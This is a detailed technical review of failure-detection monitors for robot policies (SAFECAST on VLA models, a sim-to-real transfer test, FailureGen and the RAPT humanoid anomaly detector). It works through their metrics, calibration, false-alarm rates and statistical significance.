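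They built four monitors for each policy. One used only unaltered rollouts, as SAFE does. The others added altered rollouts to training, to calibration, or to both. SAFECAST is the version that added them to both.

### F1 and the alarm that never stops

The table shows F1 averaged over 30 random seeds and nine target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%. A lower target means a higher threshold and fewer alarms. The paper uses "conservative" inconsistently, for low targets in one place and high targets in another.

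| F1 | Simulation, π0 | Simulation, OpenVLA | Real arm, π0 | Real arm, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every rollout | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |
| Unaltered data only (SAFE) | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Altered data in training | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.584 | 0.811 |
| Altered data in calibration | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| Altered data in both (SAFECAST) | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |

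An alarm that goes off on every rollout catches all failures, and its precision equals the share p of rollouts that fail, so its F1 is 2p/(1+p). Solving for p gives failure rates on the real arm of about 58% for π0 and 62% for π0-FAST.

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in all four settings. But on the real arm with π0, its F1 of 0.541 is still far below the constant alarm's 0.732, and no version of the monitor exceeded 0.665 at any target. At a 10% target, SAFE's F1 was 0.169, so it caught roughly 9 to 16% of failures, and SAFECAST's was 0.303, or roughly 18 to 31%. A constant alarm is useless because the robot would never finish anything, so a monitor with a lower F1 isn't necessarily worse. But the lower F1 here does show that the monitor missed most failures at the targets an owner might choose.

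Averaging F1 over the nine targets also hides differences between the monitors. Five of the targets allow the alarm to interrupt at least half of all successful attempts. With OpenVLA in simulation, the four monitors have almost the same F1 at those five targets. This reduces SAFECAST's average lead over SAFE to 0.014, compared with 0.065 at the 10% target, where SAFECAST's F1 is 0.942.

On the real arm, adding altered data to training alone gave a higher F1 than adding it to both stages. The difference was larger at a 10% target, where training alone scored 0.453 against 0.303 for π0 and 0.770 against 0.686 for π0-FAST. OpenVLA showed the same pattern in simulation at a 2% target, where altered training alone scored 0.930 and SAFECAST scored 0.767, lower than both SAFE and the constant alarm.

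This is probably because successful rollouts in altered scenes have higher scores, which push the threshold up and make the monitor miss more failures. Recalibration is supposed to raise the threshold when the old one interrupts too many successes. But avoiding false alarms raises F1 only slightly when most rollouts fail, as they do in these three settings. Judging the calibration would require the false-alarm rates, which the paper does not report.

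### An area that depends on the sweep

The paper's other measure is called ROC-AUC but differs from the usual one. Rajaprakash and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate and the detection rate at each target, joined these points into a curve and took the area under it. Their curve covers only the false-alarm rates reached in the sweep of targets, whereas an ordinary ROC curve covers every rate from 0 to 1.

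Suppose a monitor catches every failure while its false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 50% over the sweep. Its measured area is 0.30, although its ordinary ROC-AUC is at least 0.80. A monitor that always raises an alarm produces a single point, so its measured area is zero, while its ordinary ROC-AUC would be 0.5. A measured area below 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a monitor is worse than chance, and a higher area may only mean that the sweep covered a wider range of false-alarm rates.

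| Area under the swept points | Simulation, π0 | Simulation, OpenVLA | Real arm, π0 | Real arm, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data only (SAFE) | 0.327 | 0.594 | 0.263 | 0.550 |
| Altered data in training | 0.428* | 0.651 | 0.265 | 0.662* |
| Altered data in calibration | 0.438* | 0.678* | 0.342* | 0.658* |
| Altered data in both (SAFECAST) | 0.447* | 0.801 | 0.381* | 0.666* |

An asterisk marks a difference from SAFE that remains significant after correction for multiple tests. SAFECAST has the largest area in every column, but two of its leads disappear when the sweep starts at a target of 2% instead of 10%. Altered training alone then has a slightly larger area for π0-FAST (0.709 against 0.701) and ties with SAFECAST for π0 in simulation.

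The simulated π0 results allow a better reading. Rajaprakash and colleagues report that these monitors caught practically every failure at every target. In that case, F1 depends only on the false-alarm rate f and the numbers of failed and successful test rollouts, which were 860 and 1,546:

f = (2 · 860 / 1,546) · (1/F1 − 1).

| Target | SAFE | Altered data in training | Altered data in calibration | SAFECAST |
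|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 22% | 23% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 47% | 39% | 44% | 41% |
| 90% | 59% | 57% | 59% | 58% |

These rates are approximate because they come from averages over seeds, but they fit the published areas. Between the first row and the last, the false-alarm rate rises by 33 percentage points for SAFE, whose area is 0.327, and by 45 points for SAFECAST, whose area is 0.447. The larger area is a real improvement in this case, because it comes from SAFECAST raising fewer false alarms at the low targets. SAFECAST's false-alarm rates are close to their targets between 10% and 30%, and altering the data at either stage produces most of the gain. The ordinary ROC-AUC would be at least 0.87 for SAFECAST and 0.73 for SAFE.

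### Catching every failure

A monitor that catches every failure at every threshold may not be relying on early signs of trouble. Failed rollouts in LIBERO last longer than successful ones, so SAFE's evaluation cut all rollouts to a common length. The SAFECAST paper doesn't describe this step or report how early the alarms came. If failed rollouts ran to the time limit, the monitor had many extra steps to cross its threshold.

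In LIBERO-Plus, the kind of change also helps predict failure. In Fei and colleagues' results, π0 succeeded in only 7% of altered bowl tasks when the arm started in a different pose and 18% when the camera had moved. It succeeded in 59% with rewritten instructions and about 90% with each of the other four kinds of change. A score based only on the kind of change would have an ordinary ROC-AUC of about 0.88 on those rollouts. This can't explain why the monitors caught every failure, because about 13% of failures occurred under the four milder kinds. But it makes a good ranking on the pooled benchmark weak evidence that a probe can tell a good attempt from a bad one under the same conditions. Separate results for each kind of change would show whether it can.

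### Which differences survive correction

Rajaprakash and colleagues compared each of the three altered versions with SAFE in each of the four settings. They tested the twelve differences in area for significance, but not the differences in F1. They used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests, so a p-value had to be below about 0.004. Nine of the twelve differences were significant.

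With OpenVLA in simulation, SAFECAST's area exceeded SAFE's by an average of 0.20, the largest gain in the table, but with a p-value of 0.026 it failed the significance test. With 30 seeds, this implies that the difference had a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 across seeds, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The sweep probably covered most of the false-alarm range with some seeds and little of it with others. Altered training alone also failed the test, both with OpenVLA in simulation and with π0 on the real arm. The π0 result is odd because the same change produced the largest F1 gain on the real arm, so area and F1 clearly measure different things.

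The seeds all use the same recorded rollouts, so a significant difference would probably recur if someone repeated the training and sampling with different seeds. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen with new recordings, particularly on the real arm, where a calibration set contains between 14 and 31 successes. The paper doesn't give the number of real test rollouts.

### Which changes helped

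To separate the effects of visual and language changes, Rajaprakash and colleagues used distractors alone, paraphrases alone, or the two together. The combination gave the best F1 for both policies. For OpenVLA, it raised the peak F1 to 0.959, from 0.922 with distractors alone. The combination also gave the largest area under the curve for OpenVLA, but not for π0.

| Area, averaged along the sweep | OpenVLA | π0 |
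|---|---|---|
| Distractors only | 0.484 | 0.469 |
| Paraphrases only | 0.484 | 0.441 |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.561 | 0.282 |

These figures are lower than SAFECAST's areas in the main comparison because they measure a different quantity. The area accumulates as the target rises, and averaging the area reached at each of the thirteen targets from 10% to 90% reproduces both figures in the bottom row.

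For π0, a larger area is probably a bad sign. If the monitor already catches every failure at the lowest target, raising the target can add area only by adding false alarms. The lower F1 of the single-change versions also suggests this. Rajaprakash and colleagues partly attribute π0's unusual areas to the imbalance between successes and failures in the test set. But the detection rate depends only on failed rollouts and the false-alarm rate only on successful ones, so changing the proportion of failures would not systematically change either rate.

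SAFECAST also tested more kinds of change in simulation: three lighting conditions, three table surfaces, instructions in the passive voice, and instructions that told the robot not to put the bowl "anywhere except on the plate". Combining changes of one type, such as all three lighting conditions, worked at least as well as using any one of them. But the larger pools generally did worse than distractors and paraphrases together, except on π0's area, where higher isn't clearly better.

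Rajaprakash and colleagues conclude that naively adding changes doesn't help. But their new pools, as they define them, combine unaltered rollouts with the new changes and leave out the original distractors and paraphrases. The experiment therefore didn't test whether adding lighting changes to a pool that already had distractors would help. They also kept the number of training updates fixed, so the probe saw each example less often in a larger pool. Still, the result suggests that choosing changes because they share a name with those in the test may not help. LIBERO-Plus includes new lighting and new textures, and data with those changes did not produce a better monitor for it.

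Another experiment reversed the goal, so the robot succeeded only if the bowl did not end up on the plate. π0's success rate fell from above 90% to between 50% and 60%, and adding these rollouts didn't improve failure detection overall. Fei and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same weakness. When they changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the butter, the robots often picked up the soup anyway. A probe may miss the failure when an arm smoothly carries out the wrong task, and a contrast set that always preserves the task contains few such failures.

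### Guessing the coming shift

A mixed calibration set matches deployment only if deployment contains the same mixture. In the kitchen example from the first section, successful rollouts score 1 higher in the new kitchen than in the old one. If an engineer calibrates on equal numbers of successes from both, the threshold for a 10% false-alarm target is 1.94. The alarm then interrupts 3% of successes in the old kitchen and 17% in the new one, down from 39% under the old threshold. It catches 86% of failures in each kitchen. This is a sensible compromise if the robot works equally often in both kitchens, but the false-alarm rate is not 10% in either. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore a formal guarantee and that detection may still degrade under changes outside the contrast set.

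SAFECAST's simulated contrast sets left out the changes that hurt π0 most. By Fei and colleagues' figures, new camera positions and new starting poses account for about 70% of π0's failures on the altered bowl tasks. These two changes have a limited effect on the average false-alarm rate, because only successes can trigger false alarms and the two changes supply only about 6% of successes. But an overall false-alarm rate of 13% could still include every one of those successes, so an owner who moves the camera could find that the monitor stops every attempt that would have worked.

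The severity of a change matters as well as its kind. SAFECAST's paraphrases mostly replace "pick up" with "lift" or "grab", whereas one rewritten instruction in LIBERO-Plus calls a plate "the flat surface used for holding food" and a stove "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". The simulated contrast sets also mostly change one thing at a time. When Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on a variant of OpenVLA, it succeeded in 72% of rollouts with rearranged objects, 57% with a moved camera and 36% with both. If the two effects were independent, the last figure would be 41%. A monitor prepared for each change separately may therefore be unprepared for both at once.

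The policy may also improve faster than the monitor's data. In *RoboSeed*, a model called ABot-M0 succeeded in 86% of the altered bowl tasks, and *CogACT2* (2026) reports 94.6% success across all of LIBERO-Plus. A more reliable policy needs its own probe and rollouts, and each alarm is less likely to be correct. If a monitor catches every failure and interrupts 13% of successes, 81% of its alarms are correct with π0, but only about 30% would be correct with a policy that succeeds 94.6% of the time.

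## SAFECAST's transfer test: simulated training, real calibration

Simulated rollouts can also train the probe of a monitor meant for a physical robot. In a SAFECAST experiment, Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a probe on simulated rollouts of π0, set its threshold on real ones and tested the monitor on their Franka arm. Its average F1 was 0.523, against 0.478 for a monitor trained and calibrated on real rollouts. They conclude that training in simulation gives better probes than using real rollouts alone. However, another of their monitors that used only real rollouts averages 0.550 over fifteen targets, and they give no error estimate for the transfer result. Both thresholds in the experiment were set on real rollouts, so it doesn't test whether simulation can replace real trials for calibration.

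### Seven times the rollouts, but fewer failures

The transfer version of the monitor works as follows.

1. Run π0 on the simulated bowl tasks of LIBERO-Spatial and record its activations.
2. Train the probe on these rollouts alone.
3. Run the finished probe on real rollouts from the contrast set and set the threshold from the scores of the successful ones.
4. Test the monitor on other real rollouts with larger changes.

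The abstract calls this "sim-to-real calibration", which is confusing because the calibration used only real data. The test used simulation only to train the failure score.

If the probe used both unaltered and altered simulated rollouts, as SAFECAST normally does, it learned from 508 successes and 31 failures, while the all-real probe learned from 23 successes and 53 failures. The simulated set was therefore seven times as large, with 22 times as many successes but fewer failures.

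π0 rarely failed at the simulated tasks, although simulation is usually meant to supply failures. On the real arm, it failed in most of its training rollouts. If simulation improved the probe, the improvement probably came from the many additional successful attempts or from another difference between the simulated and real sets.

Training in simulation also saves only some robot time, because calibration still needs real rollouts. The transfer version avoided 76 real training rollouts, but its real contrast set for calibration contains 30 rollouts, only nine of them successes. A conformal threshold based on nine successes can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 10%. Even with the threshold set at the highest of the nine scores, about one in seven such calibration sets would give a true false-alarm rate above 20%.

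### Which all-real version to compare

All-real SAFECAST has an F1 of 0.541 on this arm in the main results but 0.478 in the appendix, where the version trained in simulation has 0.523. Both all-real figures come from the same monitor, averaged over different target false-alarm rates. The main results use nine targets from 10% to 90%, while the 0.478 is an average over all fifteen published targets. The six additional targets are all below 50%, where the monitor's F1 is lower. Its F1 rises from 0.203 at a 2% target to 0.665 at a 90% target. Comparing 0.523 with 0.541 would suggest that simulated training did worse, but those two figures are probably averages over different targets.

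The same fifteen-target average is easy to calculate for the other all-real monitors.

| Monitor on the real arm, π0 | Probe trained on | Threshold set on | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Real, unaltered | Real, unaltered | 0.350 |
| Altered data in calibration | Real, unaltered | Real, both kinds | 0.378 |
| SAFECAST | Real, both kinds | Real, both kinds | 0.478 |
| Transfer version | Simulated | Real, altered | 0.523 |
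| Altered data in training | Real, both kinds | Real, unaltered | 0.550 |

The best all-real monitor has a higher F1 than the transfer version. It uses the same probe as all-real SAFECAST but sets its threshold using only unaltered rollouts, which probably lowers the threshold and produces more alarms. That difference makes 0.478 a fairer comparison for judging the simulated probe by itself. But the broader claim that simulated training beats using real rollouts alone doesn't hold for F1.

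Assuming the transfer test used the main real test set, both versions score well below the F1 of 0.732 achieved by raising an alarm on every rollout. A more informative baseline is an alarm that goes off at random in a share α of rollouts, because its false-alarm rate is also α and can be set to match each target exactly. Its F1 is 2pα/(p + α), where p is the failure rate. With this test set's failure rate of about 58%, that averages 0.408 over the fifteen targets. The all-real version scores 0.07 above this average, and the transfer version 0.115 above it.

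The appendix gives no standard deviation, confidence interval or p-value for the transfer result, and the paper's significance tests cover the four main monitors but not this experiment. The size of the real test set is also missing, so the uncertainty can't be calculated. If the set had 100 rollouts, for example, the F1 of one monitor at one threshold would have a standard error of about 0.06. Testing both monitors on the same rollouts cancels some of this noise, but a difference of 0.045 could still easily be due to chance. The experiment also covers only one policy, because neither OpenVLA nor π0-FAST had rollouts in both settings.

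### An area of 0.410 against 0.228

The difference looks larger on the paper's own version of ROC-AUC, the area under the swept points. The transfer version scores 0.410 and the all-real version 0.228. But 0.228 doesn't match the paper's other results for all-real SAFECAST, whether the area is taken at the end of the sweep or averaged along it. The area reaches 0.394 by the end, or 0.381 if the sweep starts at a 10% target. The average, which the paper uses to compare types of altered data, is 0.16 over fifteen targets, 0.19 over the thirteen from 10% upwards and 0.22 over the nine in the main results.

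The appendix's 0.410 could be either the area at the end of the sweep or an average along it. If it is the area at the end, the matching all-real figure is 0.394 and the lead almost disappears. It would also be no sign of skill, since the random alarm described above would reach 0.405 over the same range of targets. If 0.410 is an average, it is surprisingly high. Only a very accurate monitor, or one that raises far more false alarms than the targets allow, could reach it, and an average F1 of 0.523 rules out a very accurate monitor. Publishing the false-alarm and detection rates at each target would settle which quantity the appendix reports.

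### Other explanations for the gain

If the gain in F1 is real, the simplest explanation is that the probe had more training data. A probe trained on 76 rollouts of cubes and markers can easily learn details of those scenes and then do worse on new objects and tasks. More real rollouts might have helped just as much as simulated ones. Simulation would still be useful in practice because simulated rollouts are easier to collect, but that would not make a simulated rollout as informative as a real one.

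A fairer test would train both probes on equal numbers of rollouts, for example 23 successes and 31 failures from each source, and then add simulated rollouts in stages. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) ran a related check on another monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They cut its simulated data to match the counts in the robot data, and the monitor still ranked simulated rollouts well.

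The mix of outcomes also differs. Failures make up 70% of the real training set but only 6% of the simulated one, so simulation made the classes less balanced. If SAFECAST kept SAFE's equal weighting of the two outcomes, each simulated failure counted as much as 16 successes, while each real success counted as much as about two failures. The simulated probe therefore had many examples of success to learn from and few of failure, while the real probe had more examples of failure. This difference could change the probe's scores even if both sets came from the same robot.

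Third, the transfer version may just have raised more alarms. An alarm that went off at random in 41% of rollouts would have an F1 of 0.478 on this test set, and one that went off in 48% would have an F1 of 0.523. Raising the alarm rate by seven percentage points could therefore produce the whole difference, even if the monitor were no better at distinguishing failures from successes.

The calibration sets may have contributed to such an increase. According to the paper, the transfer version set its threshold on altered rollouts alone, while all-real SAFECAST also used 14 successes from unaltered scenes. If so, the two versions differed in calibration as well as training. With nine successes, even a threshold set at the highest score gives false alarms on 10% of new successes on average, compared with about 4% with 23 successes. The smaller set would therefore allow more false alarms at the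 lowest false-alarm targets. But successes in altered scenes tend to score higher, which raises the threshold. Only the measured false-alarm rates could show the net effect.

### Two versions of π0

The simulated and real policies almost certainly had different weights. Physical Intelligence (2025), which developed π0, released one version fine-tuned for LIBERO and another fine-tuned on the DROID demonstrations. Rajaprakash and colleagues retrained the DROID version for their real arm with LoRA, which trains small additions to a network and leaves its original weights fixed. They don't name the version they ran in simulation, but it succeeded in 96% of unaltered rollouts, which suggests it was fine-tuned for LIBERO.

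*SAFECAST* therefore trained the probe on one network's activations and applied it to another's, which *SAFE* avoided by training a separate probe for each version of a policy. The two π0 versions come from the same original model and may have kept some of its features, but the same pattern of activations does not necessarily indicate failure in both.

This difference should have handicapped the simulated probe, so it doesn't readily explain the gain. But it makes the experiment harder to interpret, because if the transfer had failed, nobody could have told whether the simulated images or the different weights caused it. Since the transfer appears to have worked to some extent, it would be useful to know whether the probe would transfer better with a single policy fine-tuned on both LIBERO and real demonstrations.

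Calibration on real rollouts can correct a uniform shift in the scores, but it can't restore the probe's ability to rank failures above successes. An ordinary ROC-AUC on real rollouts would show how much of that ability the simulation-trained probe retains.

### The combinations left out

The appendix describes a comparison of three sources of training and calibration data, but its table has only two rows. According to the text, the missing row is simulation-only and gives SAFECAST's performance in simulation. That row would not show how a threshold calibrated in simulation works on the robot.

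| Probe trained on | Threshold set on | Average F1 on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 0.478 |
| Simulated | Real | 0.523 |
| Simulated | Simulated | Not reported |
| Real | Simulated | Not reported |
| Simulated and real | Real | Not reported |

All three missing combinations could be tested with rollouts that Rajaprakash and colleagues have already recorded. Their simulated calibration set for π0 contains 98 successes, enough to set a conformal threshold with a nominal false-alarm target of just over 1%. On the robot, that threshold might produce almost no false alarms or interrupt every success, depending on how the real images and the different weights shift the scores. Comparing its false-alarm rate with that of the threshold calibrated on real rollouts, using the same simulation-trained probe, would directly measure what real calibration contributes.

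Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, came closer to testing a monitor without adapting it to the robot. Their monitor estimates progress from camera images and raises an alarm when progress stalls. In simulation, they chose a setting that detected 95% of failures with 7% false alarms. The monitor transferred only weakly when they ran it unchanged on a real Franka arm, which they attribute to the external camera's limited view. If the camera misses the relevant events, the monitor's score is poor and a new threshold would not fix it. This experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of a threshold chosen in simulation either.

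The last row of the table matters most to an engineer who already has some real failures and wants to know whether synthetic ones are worth adding. Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) tested this in *FailureGen*, using generated video instead of a physics simulator. Their two-armed robot picks up a reel, passes it from one hand to the other and stacks it. They inserted arm movements from recorded failures into scenes from successful attempts. A world model, a network that predicts video from a starting image and a sequence of movements, then generated 75 failure clips.

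SAFECAST then trained a video-based detector on 66 real recordings, with and without the generated clips. In every case, it set the threshold using real validation recordings. The test data came from a separate recording session, with 36 failure events and 41 clean episodes.

| Training data | Failure examples | Other examples | Failures detected | Average precision | Clean episodes with an alarm |
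|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, equal mix | 105 | 105 | 21 of 36 | 0.31 | 4 of 41 |
| Real, more non-failure examples | 105 | 525 | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 233 | 233 | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

Average precision summarises how many alarms are correct as the threshold varies. The generated clips appear to help, and longer training can't explain their lead over the better real-only version, which received more training updates. But the two real-only rows use the same 66 recordings, and drawing more non-failure examples from them and training for longer raised the number of detected failures by seven, compared with five from adding generated clips. Santhosh and colleagues describe the comparison as preliminary. They also corrected labels and excluded recordings after inspecting false positives, which may make the false-alarm counts look better than they would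 on untouched test data.

SAFECAST changed the source, amount and mix of its training data together, so an effect of this size could explain its gain. Adding simulated rollouts to the 76 real ones might not have improved the probe further. *I-FailSense* (2025), an image-based failure detector, did best on real recordings when its classifier layers were trained only on real data.

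## RAPT: a humanoid monitor trained in simulation and recalibrated on hardware

SAFECAST's transfer test trained a probe in simulation and set its threshold on a real arm, but the results leave out the false-alarm rates. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) took the same approach with a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and did count false alarms. The monitor learned normal motion in simulation and got its thresholds from about three minutes of normal operation on the robot. It then caught 56 of 63 disturbed runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal ones. The main results include no test of the same monitor with thresholds from simulation, so they don't show how much the recalibration contributed.

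RAPT (Recurrent Anomaly Probabilistic Trajectory Model) raises an alarm when the robot's motion departs from normal, without using camera images, policy activations or examples of failure. Its detection rate is therefore the share of deliberately disturbed runs (for example, with a push or a delayed sensor) in which it raises an alarm, whether or not the robot would have fallen.

### Scoring each reading

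The monitor reads the robot's measurements of its own body (proprioception), such as joint angles, joint speeds and tilt. It receives 96 numbers for walking and 154 for dancing, 50 times a second. Munn and colleagues ran trained policies in a simulator and recorded the simulated robot's undisturbed motion. Their released dataset, the *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark*, includes six to seven hours of training motion for each of three tasks.

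A recurrent network (one with memory, like SAFE-LSTM) compresses the recent readings and tries to reproduce the current ones. It has practised only on normal motion, so it should do worse on anything else. For each reading i it gives an expected value μ_i and a spread σ_i. The score is the negative log-likelihood of the actual reading o_i:

ℓ_i = ½ log(2πσ_i²) + (o_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²).

An error of a given size adds less to a joint's score if that joint normally varies a lot. For walking, Munn and colleagues used a variant that predicts the current readings from the previous ones and the policy's last action.

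Each reading has its own threshold, and so does the mean score over all readings. The individual thresholds are useful because a spike of 30 in one of 96 readings raises the mean by only 0.3. When Munn and colleagues compared design choices in simulation, models that used the highest reading caught 54% of disturbed episodes on average, against 40% for models that used the mean.

### Three minutes on the robot

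The recalibration changes the thresholds and leaves the network alone.

1. Check that the robot is working normally, then run its usual policy. The hardware tests used three runs of one minute each. (The calibration log in the released data lasts about 2.3 minutes.)
2. Compute the scores at every step, which gives about 9,000 scores for each reading.
3. Set each reading's threshold at its highest score plus five standard deviations.
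4. Set the threshold for the mean score at its highest value plus three standard deviations. The notes to the released data describe this one slightly differently, starting from an average of maxima.
5. For a separate range check, widen the range of normal readings by a margin. The margin is 0.05 in simulation and 0.2 on hardware.
6. In use, raise an alarm as soon as any score exceeds its threshold or any reading leaves its permitted range.

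Thresholds from simulation would be too low for a real robot whose sensors, friction and delays differ from the simulated ones. Suppose the network predicts a reading with a spread of 1, and its errors in simulation follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On the robot, the sensor reads 2 units too high but is otherwise the same. If the steps are independent, 9,000 of them typically give these thresholds:

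| Calibrated in | Highest score | Standard deviation of scores | Threshold | Prediction error that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 8.5 | 0.7 | 12.1 | More than 4.7 units |
| Hardware | 17.2 | 2.1 | 27.8 | More than 7.3 units |

With the threshold from simulation, this one harmless offset triggers an alarm about every six seconds. Recalibration practically stops these alarms, but the network's predictions are still 2 units off. A new fault has to push the reading up by another 5.3 units or down by 9.3, whereas 4.7 in either direction was enough in simulation. Subtracting the calibration run's average error before scoring would avoid this loss of sensitivity for a constant offset, but the published rule doesn't include that step.

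Munn and colleagues preferred these margins to a conformal threshold because three calibration runs were too few for the threshold to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 25%, though the margins don't guarantee any particular rate.

### A 37% gain in simulation

The simulated tests covered walking, two dances and throwing, with five policies per task. Half of the episodes were undisturbed, and each of the rest had one of 15 kinds of disturbance, including frozen sensors, swapped readings, delays and changed friction. The table compares RAPT with LSTM-VAE, the strongest of four other monitors. Like RAPT, LSTM-VAE is a recurrent network that learns to reconstruct normal readings. Both include the range check.

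| Disturbed episodes caught at 0.5% false alarms | Walking | Dance 102 | Gangnam dance | Throwing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT | 74% | 67% | 75% | 72% | 72% |
| LSTM-VAE | 36% | 44% | 42% | 30% | 38% |

The averages differ by 34 percentage points, but the abstract reports a gain of 37%. That figure is almost certainly in percentage points too, because it matches the difference between RAPT without the range check (75%) and LSTM-VAE with it (38%). RAPT caught nearly twice as many disturbed episodes as LSTM-VAE.

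According to the *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark*, the evaluation takes the cut-off from the ROC curve of the test episodes themselves, at the point where 0.5% of the normal ones raise an alarm, rather than from the margin rule. The 0.5% false-alarm rate therefore can't show whether an engineer who calibrates beforehand would get the same rate. Other versions of the calibration formula changed the detection rate by less than one percentage point, so the simulated benchmark hardly tests the recalibration.

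A rate of 0.5% per episode is also less strict than it sounds, because walking episodes in the released test set last at most 20 seconds. If false alarms came at a constant rate, 0.5% per 20 seconds would mean a 14% chance of at least one in ten minutes and a 59% chance in an hour.

The released data support training the monitor in simulation. When it was trained on a quarter of the motion, the detection rate fell from 70% to 57% for walking, from 70% to 61% for one dance and from 63% to 61% for the other. These figures come from a single random seed, but they suggest that training benefits from hours of normal motion, which few laboratories could record and check on a physical humanoid.

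### Seventy-eight runs on hardware

| | Disturbed runs caught | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 of 63 (89%) | 1 of 15 |
| RAPT alone | 54 of 63 (86%) | 1 of 15 |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 of 63 (29%) | 2 of 15 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 of 63 (29%) | 9 of 15 |
| Isolation forest | 16 of 63 (25%) | 2 of 15 |

RAPT leads LSTM-VAE by 60 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper reported a hardware gain of only 12.5% over a range check, a simple test of whether readings are within bounds. That version had 24 disturbed runs and three normal ones. RAPT with the range check caught 18 of the disturbed runs, and the range check alone caught 15. The difference of three runs is 12.5 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms. Without the range check, RAPT caught 16, one more than the range check alone. The larger table has no row for the range check alone, so it is unclear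 how much the network adds over all 63 runs.

The 78 runs include the 27 earlier ones, so RAPT with the range check must have caught 38 of the 39 other disturbed runs, compared with 18 of the first 24. A safety stop cut many disturbed runs short. The released data, which also contain 39 disturbed runs, include several logs of 1 to 22 steps, less than half a second, because the fault upset the robot immediately. An alarm in such a run counts as a detection but may leave no time to prevent a fall.

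With one false alarm in 15 normal runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 normal runs with no false alarms. The normal runs were demanding, however. They lasted up to ten minutes, and Munn and colleagues did half of the longer ones the day after calibration, which gives some evidence that the thresholds still work the next day.

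Anyone could now use the released files to run the missing comparison for walking, without running the robot again. The files contain simulated training and calibration data, the real calibration run and 50 labelled hardware runs, 11 of them normal. Applying the simulated and the recalibrated thresholds to those 50 runs would show how many false alarms the recalibration prevents and how many detections it loses.

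### What a short normal run can miss

A three-minute calibration may miss some of a robot's harmless behavior. If a G1 stumbles and recovers once every ten minutes on average, the calibration has a 74% chance of containing no stumble. The thresholds would then reflect only smooth walking, and only the added margins could prevent a false alarm at the first stumble. RAPT's one false alarm on hardware came in a deliberately difficult ten-minute run, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

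Rare events also affected the results in simulation. One of the dances had about 300 normal test episodes, so one or two near-falls determined the cut-off for a 0.5% false-alarm rate, which made the detection rate unstable. The released test set therefore has 544 more normal episodes.

A longer calibration run would record more of these events. But the highest score can only rise as the run gets longer, so one near-fall may raise the thresholds enough that the monitor misses real faults later. A percentile would stabilize with more data, though estimating a very high one takes far more than three minutes of data.

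### What recalibration can hide

If a knee motor is already failing during the calibration run, its errors become part of what counts as normal. *RAPT* therefore calls for "verified" normal data, so the method depends on someone checking that data correctly. While Munn and colleagues were setting up the robot, the monitor flagged wrist joints whose control gains were too low, a mistake the range check had missed. If they had recalibrated with the wrong gains in place, the monitor might never have flagged those joints.

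*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines a similar problem for conformal methods. Abnormal cases in the calibration data usually have high scores, so they make a detector too reluctant to raise alarms and can substantially reduce detections. RAPT's rule is probably more vulnerable, because a single bad step among 9,000 can set the maximum and also increases the standard deviation, which the rule multiplies by five. A few such steps would barely move a percentile.

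Thresholds from simulation offer some protection because they do not depend on the condition of the particular robot. Munn and colleagues recommend simulated thresholds for finding mismatches between simulator and hardware, and recalibrated thresholds for detecting new faults. It would make sense to run the robot with the simulated thresholds first, find out why each persistent alarm occurs, and recalibrate only when the remaining causes are harmless. The score for each reading shows which joint to inspect. A language model given these scores and the joint movements identified the cause of 12 of 16 hardware failures, and 14 when it also had a camera image.

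### Why body readings may transfer better than images

A monitor that reads joint angles may transfer from simulation to a real robot more easily than a probe that reads a policy's responses to camera images. A joint angle of 30 degrees means the same thing in both settings, but a simulated kitchen differs from a real one in its light, textures and reflections. Neither RAPT nor the other experiments here compare the two kinds of monitor, so this is an inference.

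Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly*, rely on the same idea for control policies. They had a real arm repeat 20 simulated movements and compared the sensor data. Features from a standard image network had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 between simulation and reality (1 means they point in the same direction). Raw force readings had only 0.23, so not everything measured on the robot's body transfers well. The experiment couldn't test their assumption that joint readings match, because the real arm was following the simulated joint path.

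Their policies do provide indirect support. The full method includes an objective that trains the image and force features to predict how the joints move. With this objective, success rates fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points from simulation to the real arm, compared with 25.5 points without it.

Real motion would differ from simulated motion even if the joint sensors were perfectly accurate. If the real floor is more slippery or the motors respond later than in simulation, the same policy moves the legs differently, and a monitor trained on simulated motion will score the difference as abnormal. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) measures the gap between a simulated and a real legged robot from body readings alone, then adjusts the simulator to reduce it.

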